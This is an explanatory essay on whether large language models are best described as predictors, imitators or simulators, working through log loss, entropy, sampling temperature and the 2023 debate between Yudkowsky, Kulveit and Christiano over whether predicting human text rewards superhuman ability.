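# Predicting text and imitating people: the predictor versus generator distinction in language models

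## How a text predictor works and how it is made to write

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini start out this way. Their developers take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and run it over an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people. They adjust the numbers so that the words that came next in the text get a higher probability. To make the network write, a small separate program picks a next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

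The network is trained to predict text that somebody has already written, but it is then used to help produce new text. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Some call the network an imitator of the people who wrote its training text, and expect it to end up about as capable as they are. Others answer that predicting exactly what a writer will write is a different task from writing, and often a harder one. Some describe the network as a simulator that can run many characters, and others think we can learn little from the training task alone about what kind of system it produces. Part of the disagreement is about words, and the mathematics of prediction helps to separate that part from the rest.

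### Tokens, probabilities and the training penalty

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, but in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

Suppose the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The network computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the textbook's simplified example, which has only four candidates, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The network outputs only these probabilities and does not choose a word.

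Training compares the model's list of probabilities with the token that came next in the real text. The penalty, called log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 1 bit for one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Probability given to a good synonym does not reduce the penalty. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers slightly to lower the average penalty. Throughout this stage, the network predicts each token from the real text before it, whatever it predicted earlier, so it never has to continue from its own output. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice teacher forcing.

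Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which converts bits per token into a number of choices. An average loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 2³ = 8, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if there were eight equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with three words, "red", "green" and "blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". Context lowers perplexity in real language. For simple models built by counting words in the *Wall Street Journal*, they report a perplexity of 962 with no context, 170 with one preceding word, and 109 with two.

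### From single tokens to whole texts

A rule of probability theory, the chain rule, connects these small predictions to complete texts. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ it states:

P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(xₙ given everything before it)

The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. This identity holds for any source of text, even if the author did not write from left to right.

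In a tiny example language, authors write only three texts, each two tokens long. The authors start with "good" 60% of the time and "bad" 40% of the time. After "good" they write "morning" or "evening" equally often, and after "bad" they always write "luck". A model that has learned these probabilities exactly gives the following figures.

| Text | First token | Second token | Whole text | Log loss |
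|---|---|---|---|---|
| good morning | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.74 + 1 = 1.74 bits |
| good evening | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.74 + 1 = 1.74 bits |
| bad luck | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.32 + 0 = 1.32 bits |

The losses on each token add up to the loss on the whole text because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A model with a low next-token loss therefore also has a low loss on whole texts.

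A language model writes text through a procedure called sampling. It draws a first token at random according to its probabilities, appends it, runs the network on the longer text, draws again, and continues until the text ends. Models in which each token depends on those before it are called autoregressive. In the example, the model draws "good" in 60% of runs, and in half of those it then draws "morning". It therefore produces "good morning" 30% of the time, exactly as often as the writers do, and the same holds for the other two texts. Sampling from an exact predictor in this way generates texts from the same distribution as the writers' texts.

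Cao and Vempala (2025) state the general result in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that repeated next-token prediction is statistically equivalent to generating whole documents. They add that this equivalence ignores the amount of computation required, since some texts, such as a large number followed by its prime factors, are easy to compose but very hard to predict in order. A real model is also inexact, and its errors may accumulate when it writes because it builds on its own earlier tokens.

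The name GPT is ambiguous. It is short for "generative pre-trained transformer" (the transformer is the usual design of the network), and people use it both for the trained network alone and for the network together with the sampling loop. The network alone only maps a text to a list of probabilities, but adding the loop makes it a generator, as a human author is. People who disagree about whether GPT is a predictor or a generator may be using the name for different things.

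A network trained only in this way on existing text is called a base model. Developers turn a base model into an assistant or an agent through post-training, which is further training on chosen examples or by reward.

### Temperature

Developers rarely sample from the unmodified probabilities. One alternative is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time. It always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and Jurafsky and Martin describe the results as generic and often repetitive. It can also miss the most probable text. In the three-text language, greedy decoding starts with "good" because 0.6 is more than 0.4, so it never produces "bad luck", the most common text.

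Plain sampling has the opposite weakness of picking too many tokens that are odd in context. Each odd token has a tiny probability, but the vocabulary contains so many that together they come up often enough to spoil sentences. This happens because real models are not exact predictors. Sampling from an exact predictor would produce odd tokens only as often as authors write them.

The usual compromise is to set a temperature, a number by which the program divides every raw score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and so favours the likely tokens, while one above 1 narrows the gaps and makes the probabilities more even. In the "So long and thanks for" example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at temperature 0.1, and falls to 0.27 at temperature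 10.

At any temperature other than 1, the generator generally produces texts with different probabilities from those the predictor assigns. At temperature 0.5, the exact model of the three-text language begins with "good" 69% of the time. "Good morning" then appears in about 35% of samples, although authors write it 30% of the time, and "bad luck" drops from 40% to 31%. The network is unchanged and its predictions are still perfect, so judging a model by its writing means judging both the network and the sampling settings.

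### Why a perfect predictor still has a loss

The exact model in the example has a loss of 1.74 bits on each of two texts and 1.32 bits on the third, for an average of 1.57 bits. No model can have a lower average loss, because the writers' choices vary and the preceding text doesn't reveal them. This minimum is the entropy of the source. Jurafsky and Martin treat entropy as the lower bound, though they remark earlier that a perfect language model would give every next word a probability of 1, which could only be true of a text with no entropy.

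An inexact model pays extra. Suppose a model gives "good" 0.9 and "bad" 0.1, and is otherwise correct. Its average loss is 2.02 bits, which is 0.45 more than necessary. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the model from the true distribution:

average loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The entropy depends only on the text, so training can only reduce the other term. When one model has a lower next-token loss than another, its distribution over whole documents is therefore closer to that of the training text by a corresponding amount. Cao and Vempala use this relation in their proof.

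Nobody knows the entropy of real language, and next-token prediction began as an attempt to measure it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, giving the right letter after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly, or 69%, and made most mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways. In a second version, the person kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon counted the guesses. The first guess was right for 79 of 102 symbols. Shannon used such counts to derive bounds on the entropy. With 100 letters of context, he put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.76 if all 27 symbols were equally likely. Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh repeated the experiment with 184 volunteers in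 *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) and found an upper bound of about 1.2 bits per character.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, observe that language models are now trained to do essentially what success at Shannon's game requires. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that the player tries to name the right letter, while a language model tries to get the probabilities right. The tasks do differ in this way. In the three-text language, a player who thinks "good" has a 51% chance and one who thinks it has a 99% chance will both guess "good" first and score the same, but their log losses will differ sharply. Shannon got a range instead of a single figure because he recorded the order of the guesses but not how confident the player was in them.

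A language model supplies the missing probabilities, and its average loss on real text is an upper bound on the entropy. Scheibner and colleagues measured this loss for four models of between one and eight billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). On web pages the loss per character was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, although on poetry it did seem to level off. Shannon had read his own results as approaching a plateau at around 100 letters. The lowest achievable loss depends on how much of the text the predictor can see and use, and nobody has found it for ordinary English prose. There is no direct way to tell how much of a model's loss on real text comes from the model's error and how much from the writers' unpredictability.

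### What "imitating humans" can mean

People who say that language models imitate humans may mean that a model's output has the same distribution as human text, that a judge would take the output for human writing, or that the model produces it by the same internal process a person uses. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Matching the distribution guarantees passing. Cao and Vempala treat a judge as a function that reads a stretch of text and answers yes or no, and show that its ability to tell the model from the source goes to zero as the KL divergence does. But a model can pass without matching the distribution. Consider a model of the three-text language that writes "good morning" and "good evening" equally often and never writes "bad luck". A judge who reads one sample at a time can find no fault with it, since authors write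 both. But the model is a terrible predictor, because it gives zero probability to a text that turns up 40% of the time, which makes its log loss infinite.

Neither kind of success shows how the system works internally. Shannon noticed a version of this in 1951. He pointed out that a mathematically identical twin of the person guessing could recover the whole passage from the record of guesses, because the twin would make the same guesses at the same points. Shannon then argued that if good prediction needs only a limited number of preceding letters, a complete list of the person's guesses for every possible sequence of that length could replace the twin. The list would give the same answers, although only the twin would think as the guesser does.

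A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is trained directly to produce samples that pass as real data. One network generates samples, and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real data. The generator is trained to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real, but it never has to account for any particular real example.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, worked out how this differs from prediction. Write P for the distribution of real text and Q for the model's. Training on log loss minimises KL[P‖Q], which averages over real texts and penalises the model for assigning them low probability. Huszár argues that KL[Q‖P] is the right measure when a judge who knows what real text is like looks at the model's samples. It averages over the model's own output and penalises the model for writing what real authors would not. The model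 that never writes "bad luck" scores infinity on the first measure and 0.74 bits on the second. By his analysis, adversarial training approximately minimises a quantity between the two. Both measures reach zero only when Q equals P, so the choice between them matters only for models that cannot fit the data fully. Under log loss, such models tend to spread probability too widely, whereas under the reverse measure they tend to produce safe text and leave out some of what real authors write.

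The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the same contrast in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), an essay that gave the current dispute much of its vocabulary. Yudkowsky considers web pages that list hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a string of characters that is quick to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. A system that has to fool a discriminator can pick any text, compute its hash and print the hash first, whereas a system that has to predict the page sees only the hash and must work out the text behind it. Yudkowsky assumes that the discriminator can compute hashes itself. If it couldn't, a generator could print random characters in place of the hashes.

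## The view that predicting people is harder than being one

People who expect language models to level off at about human ability often argue that a program trained to match human writing should end up about as clever as the people who wrote it. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had heard this from skilled Google engineers, who thought that even a huge network could not exceed human intelligence because the internet is at that level. Yudkowsky published the post in April 2023 to answer this argument.

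Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He argues that this job can require more intelligence than even the smartest of the writers had, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. He gives a series of examples in which prediction is hard for different reasons.

### Texts that give the answer first

Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The author can pick two primes, such as 89 and 97, and multiply them to get 8,633. A predictor sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to find 89, after which it can get 97 by division. This is easy with small primes. With primes of 300 digits, the multiplication is still easy, but factoring the product is, as far as anyone knows, far out of reach. A predictor that cannot factor the product has to spread its probability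 over an enormous number of candidates, so its log loss on the first prime is nearly 1,000 bits. For one that could factor it, the loss would be about one bit. Yudkowsky grants that GPT will not manage this for large primes, and uses the example only to show that predicting text need not be as easy as writing it.

Yudkowsky's pages of hashes have the same structure, because the predictor has to reverse a calculation that was quick for the author. He generalises that predicting a particular example takes more intelligence than generating a realistic one.

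Both examples depend on the order of the text. If the author wrote the primes first, the predictor would only have to multiply. Tom Shlomi, another commenter, pointed out that real texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it, so the difficult order also occurs outside lists of numbers.

The comparison also depends on how much freedom the imitator has. In Yudkowsky's comparison, the generator avoids reversing the hash only because it makes up the whole page. If somebody gives it a hash and asks for a continuation that will pass inspection, it has to reverse the hash too. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, considers this even harder than prediction, since a predictor can divide its probability among several candidates while a generator has to commit to one.

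### Texts that report what happened

Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a predictor that has read only the introduction and methods has to work out the result in advance. Similarly, a journalist finds out what happened on a certain day, whereas the predictor has to forecast it, and Yudkowsky suggests that no human may be smart enough to foresee some of these events. (Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters, mostly specialised systems, now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.) Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the general idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow".

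Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work through a medical case in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the third day in hospital, a patient becomes confused and starts to tremble, and the doctor's report next gives the level of ammonia in the blood. The doctor copies this from a measurement, but the predictor has to infer it from the report so far. It assigns 70% to "elevated", 20% to "normal" and 10% to other words. The word in the report is "normal", so the predictor's loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 bits if the word had been "elevated", and training adjusts its parameters to make "normal" slightly more likely.

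The prediction may have been good despite one such miss. If one in five patients like this has normal ammonia, 20% was the right probability, and the adjustments cancel out over many reports. To predict better, the network has to find details earlier in the report that separate the patients with normal levels from the others, which is much of what doctors do when they diagnose.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), an essay in the newsletter *AGI Friday*, gives a variation on this example in which the doctors don't understand the disease. It credits the idea to Yudkowsky and Soares. Patients with a new disease tell their doctors that they have farmed bats. They arrive with a cough and later develop a fever, and the doctors record this as it happens. A predictor has to fill in the fever after reading only about the bats and the cough. A weak model guesses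 "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". The essay argues that, as its predictions get more accurate, the network at some point builds a theory of the disease that none of the doctors has. It concludes that there is no clear ceiling on how smart a model could get, but does not claim that models are already smarter than people.

How far training pushes a network towards such a theory depends on the records. If nearly every patient with a cough goes on to have a fever, the simple association predicts as well as the theory would. The theory lowers the loss only where it distinguishes cases that the association treats as the same, and the network can learn it only if the training text contains enough of those cases. Part of the doctors' advantage in these examples is that they have the patient in front of them. A doctor who had to guess the next line of a colleague's report would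 be in the same position as the network.

### Texts that took longer to write than to predict

People spend hours or days on much of what they publish, but a language model predicts each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Yudkowsky guesses that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, does this in about 200 sequential steps. His example is a rap battle that a person takes an hour to write. The author may have thought of the last line first and then rewritten the opening to lead up to it. The model has to predict the opening within those few steps per token, without having the ending.

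Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who wrote the longest reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, answers that people can improvise rap too. He adds that knowing which behaviour would score best in training tells us very little about what the trained system will do. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers because the prize is large, but a large prize does not make them able to.

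### Invented words and other people's mistakes

In Yudkowsky's example, a person who is asked to make up some words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." The speaker cannot get this wrong, because anything a person makes up counts as human nonsense. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its log loss on that word is 2.3 bits, while a predictor that considered a million invented words equally likely would have a loss of about 20 bits. Yudkowsky does not say that any GPT is at this level. Kulveit doubts that any realistic system would be, and puts such a mind "way beyond superintelligence". If the speaker's choice was partly random, no predictor could reduce the loss below a certain limit.

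Predicting mistakes can also be harder than making them. Suppose a pupil who forgets to carry writes 27 + 15 = 32. The pupil needs only the faulty method. A system that predicts the whole class's homework has to know which pupils make this mistake and add correctly to predict the others. Yudkowsky compares such a system to an actress who knows a man well enough to guess which errors he will make. She makes those errors when she plays him on stage, but she is not as error-prone as he is.

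Yudkowsky and Soares extend the comparison in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, where an actress learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar individually. Learning this does not make her drunk. If it did, she would predict less well, because she might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol.

### Does training reward skill beyond the human level?

Yudkowsky first concludes that predicting people is harder than being one, and the examples support him. A network with only a typical author's abilities would still have a higher loss than necessary on lists of factors, laboratory results and other people's mistakes. Any change that improved its predictions there would lower the loss, whether or not a human could make the same predictions. Kulveit rejects much of the post but accepts this point, and says the task has unlimited difficulty in the limit. Human training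 text therefore doesn't set a ceiling on the ability that training can reward.

Training a system on a difficult task does not by itself make it capable, however. Christiano illustrates this with a version of rock paper scissors in which players see the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that picks moves at random still wins a third of the time, and if training produces a program that does no better, we learn nothing interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play. Christiano still expects predictors to become much smarter than humans in the limit. He objects only to measuring a model by the difficulty of a task it is nowhere near completing.

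A commenter called titotal raised a different objection. Suppose developers train a model only on chess games between humans. A better model would more accurately predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, for many years the world's top-ranked player. The chess program Stockfish would still easily beat it, because Stockfish's designers built it to win, not to play like Carlsen. The objection is right about the moves the model produces because, as Yudkowsky's actress example shows, a perfect performance of a person includes that person's mistakes. A model can therefore have more skill than appears in its writing.

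Shlomi replied that the user could ask the model for stronger play. If the training games list the winner before the moves, the user can begin the prompt with "White wins", and Shlomi expected superhuman play from a good enough predictor. Suppose that in some position, humans playing White choose a strong move half the time and a weak one half the time, and that White wins 80% of games after the strong move and 40% after the weak one. The strong move then appears in two thirds of the games White won, so a predictor given "White wins" will assign it a probability of 67% instead of 50%. The same shift happens at every later move. But these probabilities come from human games, so a move no human would consider remains improbable. The method should produce better play than the average in the training games, but the calculation does not show that it would beat Stockfish.

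### Would a predictor think like a person?

The second conclusion is that the network probably would not think as humans do, because, Yudkowsky argues, its task is different from being a human and harder. He points out that people don't predict how a flint handaxe will chip by behaving like a handaxe. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people often predict one another by putting themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains share the same basic structure. A network starts out with nothing like a human brain to use as a template.

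The word "harder" adds little to this argument. Kulveit observes that human brains also try to reduce errors in predicting sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting text perfectly. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made the related point that whether the thinking differs depends mostly on whether the task is different. The task is different, but that alone does not determine the method. The easiest way to predict the answer of a pupil who forgets to carry may be to do the sum without carrying. Kulveit thinks a system with limited resources will often copy human procedures for this kind of reason.

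The example of the drunks also applies only to some traits. Drunkenness would get in the way of the actress's work, so training would discourage it, but careful reasoning would help her. Similarly, a network that predicts mathematicians would do so better if it acquired some of their ways of reasoning. Yudkowsky's second conclusion is therefore reasonable for the system as a whole, but his examples do not establish it for any particular ability. Christiano also expects GPT to think in ways very unlike humans, but he attributes much of its ability to steps copied from humans.

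### Does the training task settle what the model is?

The post ends with the sentence "GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors." Yudkowsky gives less argument for this third conclusion than for the other two. When members of LessWrong, the forum where he published the post, reviewed posts from 2023, one accused it of a motte-and-bailey, which means asserting a bold claim and defending a modest one. The reviewer found almost nothing in the post to support the bold claim that GPTs are predictors, as opposed to the modest claim that developers train them on a prediction task.

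The reviewer found the same pattern in Yudkowsky's statement that the GPT task "is harder than being an actual human". The post shows that being human is not enough to do the network's task perfectly, but the same is true of human tasks, since smarter people do better at them. Another reviewer agreed with the post's conclusion about human-level limits but called this step invalid.

A defender replied that "being an actual human" refers to a level of ability, so the sentence means that a system can keep improving at the task after it reaches human level, as with practically all tasks, including chess and calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky wrote that this was his intended reading. In an earlier comment, he had also agreed that doing the network's task perfectly is not harder in principle than doing human tasks perfectly.

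This answer defends the disputed sentence by giving it the same meaning as the first conclusion. It does not support the third conclusion, because it concerns what training rewards, not what the trained system is. Alexander makes this distinction in the title of *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He describes a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly trying to predict its next sensory input, which he considers a very close, though not exact, analogue of next-token prediction. If the theory is right, the same reasoning would make people "next-sensation predictors", but we would learn little from that label about how they think or what they want.

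A base model is a predictor in the narrow sense that it takes in a text and gives probabilities for the next token. A model can be a predictor in this sense and also be an imitator or a simulator. Christiano estimated, though he was unsure, that when people in machine learning speak of "imitation", they mean models trained this way more than half the time. Yudkowsky's claim that these models are "not imitators" is therefore partly a dispute about a word, and he gives hardly any argument for "nor simulators".

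The label "next-token predictor" fits current assistants less well, because their developers train them on more than existing text. In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) accepts that the label fairly describes a base model. But he points out that in later training a model also writes new text, and tokens become more likely because the text containing them earned a high reward.

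## The view that a predictor with limited resources will copy human thinking

Kulveit and Christiano both replied to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* within a day. They accept that predicting human text can reward skill beyond the human level, but doubt that we can infer much from this about the networks developers can train. These networks have limited parameters and limited computation for each token. Kulveit argues that under these limits, the most efficient way to predict what people write is often to copy how they think.

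He does not expect this every time, because the same limits can lead a network to predict human output by a method no human uses. He thinks we have to examine each system to find out which has happened.

### Brains as predictors

According to Kulveit, the brain's task of reducing its prediction errors is as general as the network's. His example is a friend who analysed data for the paper that reported the detection of the Higgs boson. That work requires a brain to have a predictive model of what a complicated set of detectors and computers will record after a vast number of particle collisions. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander gives the everyday example of a child who learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".

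A follow-up to Kulveit's comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* adds that we can compare the difficulty of two tasks only if we also specify how well each must be done. Predicting retinal signals well enough to live as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but the second task is held to a much higher standard. At realistic levels of performance, neither task is clearly harder. GPT-4 could predict text at GPT-4's level but could not do what a human does, while humans could do what a human does but could not predict text at GPT-4's level. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no person can memorise, but this doesn't make the phone smarter.

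Another commenter objected that developers change a network whenever it predicts badly, while nobody performs brain surgery on a person after each wrong prediction. The respondent answered that the visual cortex does change slightly after each of its errors, and offered the objector a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous open conjecture in computer science. Being set a very hard task with a large reward doesn't make anyone smarter. The objector reported finding no proof, but said they had predicted their own sensory input rather well for those five minutes in a quiet room, and even better with their eyes closed.

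The joke exposes a weakness in the analogy. The two tasks may be equally hard when done perfectly, but in ordinary life a brain can go for long stretches making only easy predictions, while a network in training has to predict texts as different as court judgments and chemistry papers. The comparison also doesn't show that networks think like brains, and Kulveit himself points out that their inputs and architecture differ.

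### How a network spends its resources

Kulveit says brains and networks both face a problem of "cognitive economy", in which they have to divide limited computation among many possible predictions. Log loss counts every token equally, whether or not people care about it. Ward A, another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Someone testing a model would check whether it names Kenya, but training penalises a poor prediction of "rainy" in the same way. A skill that takes a lot of computation to learn and improves the prediction of only a few tokens therefore competes with many improvements elsewhere that take less.

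One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* considers how a network that can compute hashes but cannot reverse them would predict a page that prints a hash followed by the text it came from. If the hash uses an alphabet of 64 characters, the network does best by giving each one a probability of 1/64, for a loss of 6 bits per character. When it reaches the text, its best option is to ignore the hash and predict ordinary prose. Sampling from this network therefore produces a random string followed by an unrelated text. Another commenter described this behaviour in the GPT models of the time. When asked for the hash of a word, they gave a string with the right length and kind of characters that was otherwise nonsense.

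The network could in principle write a valid page by choosing the text before it prints the hash. The commenter argues that training would remove this strategy. The chosen text would almost never match the real page, so favouring its hash would give a higher loss than dividing the probability equally among the possible hashes. In this example, limited resources make the network a worse imitator, because the method that would produce convincing pages is a poor way to predict real ones.

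Shannon entropy doesn't depend on how much computation a prediction needs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes measures that do. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that expands a small starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. An observer with unlimited computation could try every seed and then predict the rest of the sequence, but to an observer with limited computation, the sequence is as unpredictable as coin flips. The paper uses "epiplexity" for the structure that a limited observer can learn from data, and "time-bounded entropy" for the part that remains unpredictable to that observer. The same page can therefore be full of structure for one predictor and mostly noise for a weaker one. A limited network may also never reduce its loss to the entropy of the text, however long its developers train it.

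### Systematic and random errors

Kulveit applies this reasoning to human mistakes, which he roughly divides into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that caused it, while random errors are usually not worth predicting.

A pupil who forgets to carry, and so writes 27 + 15 = 32, makes a systematic error. Suppose the pupil also makes a careless slip in one digit out of twenty, writing any of the nine other digits with equal probability. A predictor that allows for the slips but adds correctly gives the first digit of the answer a 95% chance of being 4 and about a 0.6% chance of being 3. When the pupil writes 3, the predictor's loss is 7.5 bits. A predictor that leaves out the carry gives 3 a 95% chance, and its loss is 0.07 bits. A predictor could make the same prediction by adding correctly and then working out how a missing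 carry changes the result, but this takes more steps.

The slips still add an average of 0.44 bits per digit to the second predictor's loss. To avoid this, the predictor would have to know when the pupil's attention wandered. Each slip may have had a definite cause, such as a noise in the corridor, but the homework contains no record of it. Whether an error counts as random therefore depends on the predictor's information and computing power as well as on the person who makes the error.

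This answers only part of Yudkowsky's argument about mistakes. A network that reads homework from a whole class still has to infer which pupil is writing, a skill the pupils don't need. But once it has identified the pupil, it may well follow the same faulty steps. Copying in this sense happens one procedure at a time, and a network can contain the pupil's method without using it when it does sums itself.

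Copying human thinking also has to fit within the network's available computation. A network can't reproduce an hour of someone's thought while predicting a single token. If the author wrote out the intermediate steps, each token may require only a small step from the ones before, and the network can follow the author's reasoning. If the text gives only the conclusion, the network needs a shorter method than the author's to predict it.

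### "In order to" or "via"

In his reply, Christiano asks whether a model does most of its useful thinking "in order to" predict people's words or "via" predicting them.

Suppose an article is about to report whether a central bank has cut interest rates. A model that thinks in order to predict works out what the bank probably did and uses this to predict the article. A model that thinks via prediction can instead continue an economist's notes. It predicts that the economist will look at inflation, then the last vote, then the governor's public statements, and will finally expect a cut, which becomes the model's own forecast. Christiano argues that these copied steps lead to correct conclusions in the model for the same reasons as they do in people.

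Christiano proposed a comparison to find out which kind of thinking contributes more. The model first predicts the outcome of a news story directly. It then predicts a human who thinks step by step about what will happen next. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability depends on predicting human reasoning. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects. Direct prediction can use much tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he thought imitating human steps would be the most useful way to apply models to most economically important work.

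When a model writes out reasoning, it runs once for every token, so it gets far more computation than it does for a direct answer. Better forecasts in this comparison might come mostly from the extra computation rather than from the human steps. Researchers could check this by having the model write an equally long stretch of irrelevant text before it answers, or by giving it the reasoning with the steps scrambled. The test also needs a base model, because if developers have rewarded a model for reasoning that ends in correct answers, its steps may no longer be the ones it learned by predicting people.

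Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that a nearly perfect predictor would be smart in order to predict people, and that it would gain at most a little extra computation from copying their steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before any system was close to that accurate, so he considers the question empirical for the systems that matter.

He also agrees that GPT probably doesn't work by first selecting a person to simulate and then running the simulation. A model can use many human reasoning steps without containing a complete imitation of any one person.

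### The encrypted game and the direction of training

A commenter asked Christiano why the difficulty of a task shouldn't matter when a model is far from perfect at it. He came up with the example of encrypted rock paper scissors, in which random play still wins a third of the games. He makes the same point about GPT-4, saying that reaching its loss on text is probably much easier than doing as well as a human at the human task, although predicting text perfectly is much harder than being a human. He thinks the order may reverse again if we compare nearly perfect scores on both tasks, because nearly perfect genetic fitness, the closest thing evolution has to a training goal, is probably harder to reach than a nearly perfect log loss.

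He likewise thinks that reaching GPT-4's loss on text is probably much easier than doing as well as a human at the human task, although predicting text perfectly is much harder than being a human. He also thinks a perfect score at the human task may be harder to reach than perfect text prediction. Genetic fitness is the nearest thing evolution has to a training goal, and nearly perfect fitness is probably harder to reach than a nearly perfect log loss.

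In the later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that this criticism is misdirected because it concerns the lowest possible loss, which a real system may never approach. The defender read the post as a claim about the direction in which training pushes a network that is already about as capable as a human.

Suppose the best doctors can read a patient's notes and predict the result of a medical test with 80% confidence, and are right 80% of the time. A network that does equally well has an average loss of 0.72 bits. If it uses a clue that the doctors overlook, and its confidence and accuracy both rise to 81%, its loss falls to 0.70 bits. At 85%, the loss is 0.61 bits. The way the loss is calculated does not change once the network matches the doctors, so training continues to favour further improvements in prediction.

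Predicting the test result offers many small gains, each of which lowers the loss by itself, but encrypted rock paper scissors offers hardly any. A program that has learned a little about RSA, but not enough to read the message, wins no more often than one that knows nothing. The defender is therefore right that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need perfect prediction, but it does need a series of improvements that the network has the capacity to make and enough data to learn. We can't tell how far that series goes from the difficulty of the whole task. Kulveit's side also maintained its narrower objection that even if training goes on rewarding skill above the human level, it doesn't follow that the network thinks in an unfamiliar way.

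### What evidence would separate the two views

Superhuman abilities alone would not show whether a predictor copies human thinking. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue between LessWrong users dxu and habryka, dxu asks whether a model must reach human-level intelligence internally before its output can successfully mirror human writing. Habryka strongly predicts that the model would develop many vastly superhuman abilities, such as knowing far more facts than any person and writing code much faster. Kulveit's view allows for this too. The follow-up to his comment calls GPT-4 "width superhuman" because it models the writing of all humanity, and suggests that people might still do better if each studied one other person in depth.

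Stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be a base model that forecasts better directly than by predicting how even the best human reasoners would think, especially on questions where human reasoning usually goes wrong. The copying view would gain support if a base model did much better with human reasoning steps than with the same amount of irrelevant text, or if it repeated common human fallacies when nothing in the prompt suggested a mistaken author. Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science Blog that its assistants are "shockingly human-like" and often appear to express frustration with difficult tasks, although nobody explicitly trained them to. This fits Kulveit's view, but a model could learn to predict expressions of frustration without sharing the process that produces them in people.

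According to the follow-up to Kulveit's comment, GPT-4 was likely to use a mixture of methods, some taken from human text and others that the network found itself because they helped it predict. The mixture probably depends on what people write down. Textbooks are full of worked sums, so a network can learn the steps of arithmetic from them. But people rarely explain how to tell when a line of text is about to run out of room, and a network has to predict line breaks too. Alexander describes how researchers at Anthropic found that Claude tracks the number of characters in a line as a position on a six-dimensional helix.

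## Other descriptions: a simulator of characters, or a system that was only trained on prediction

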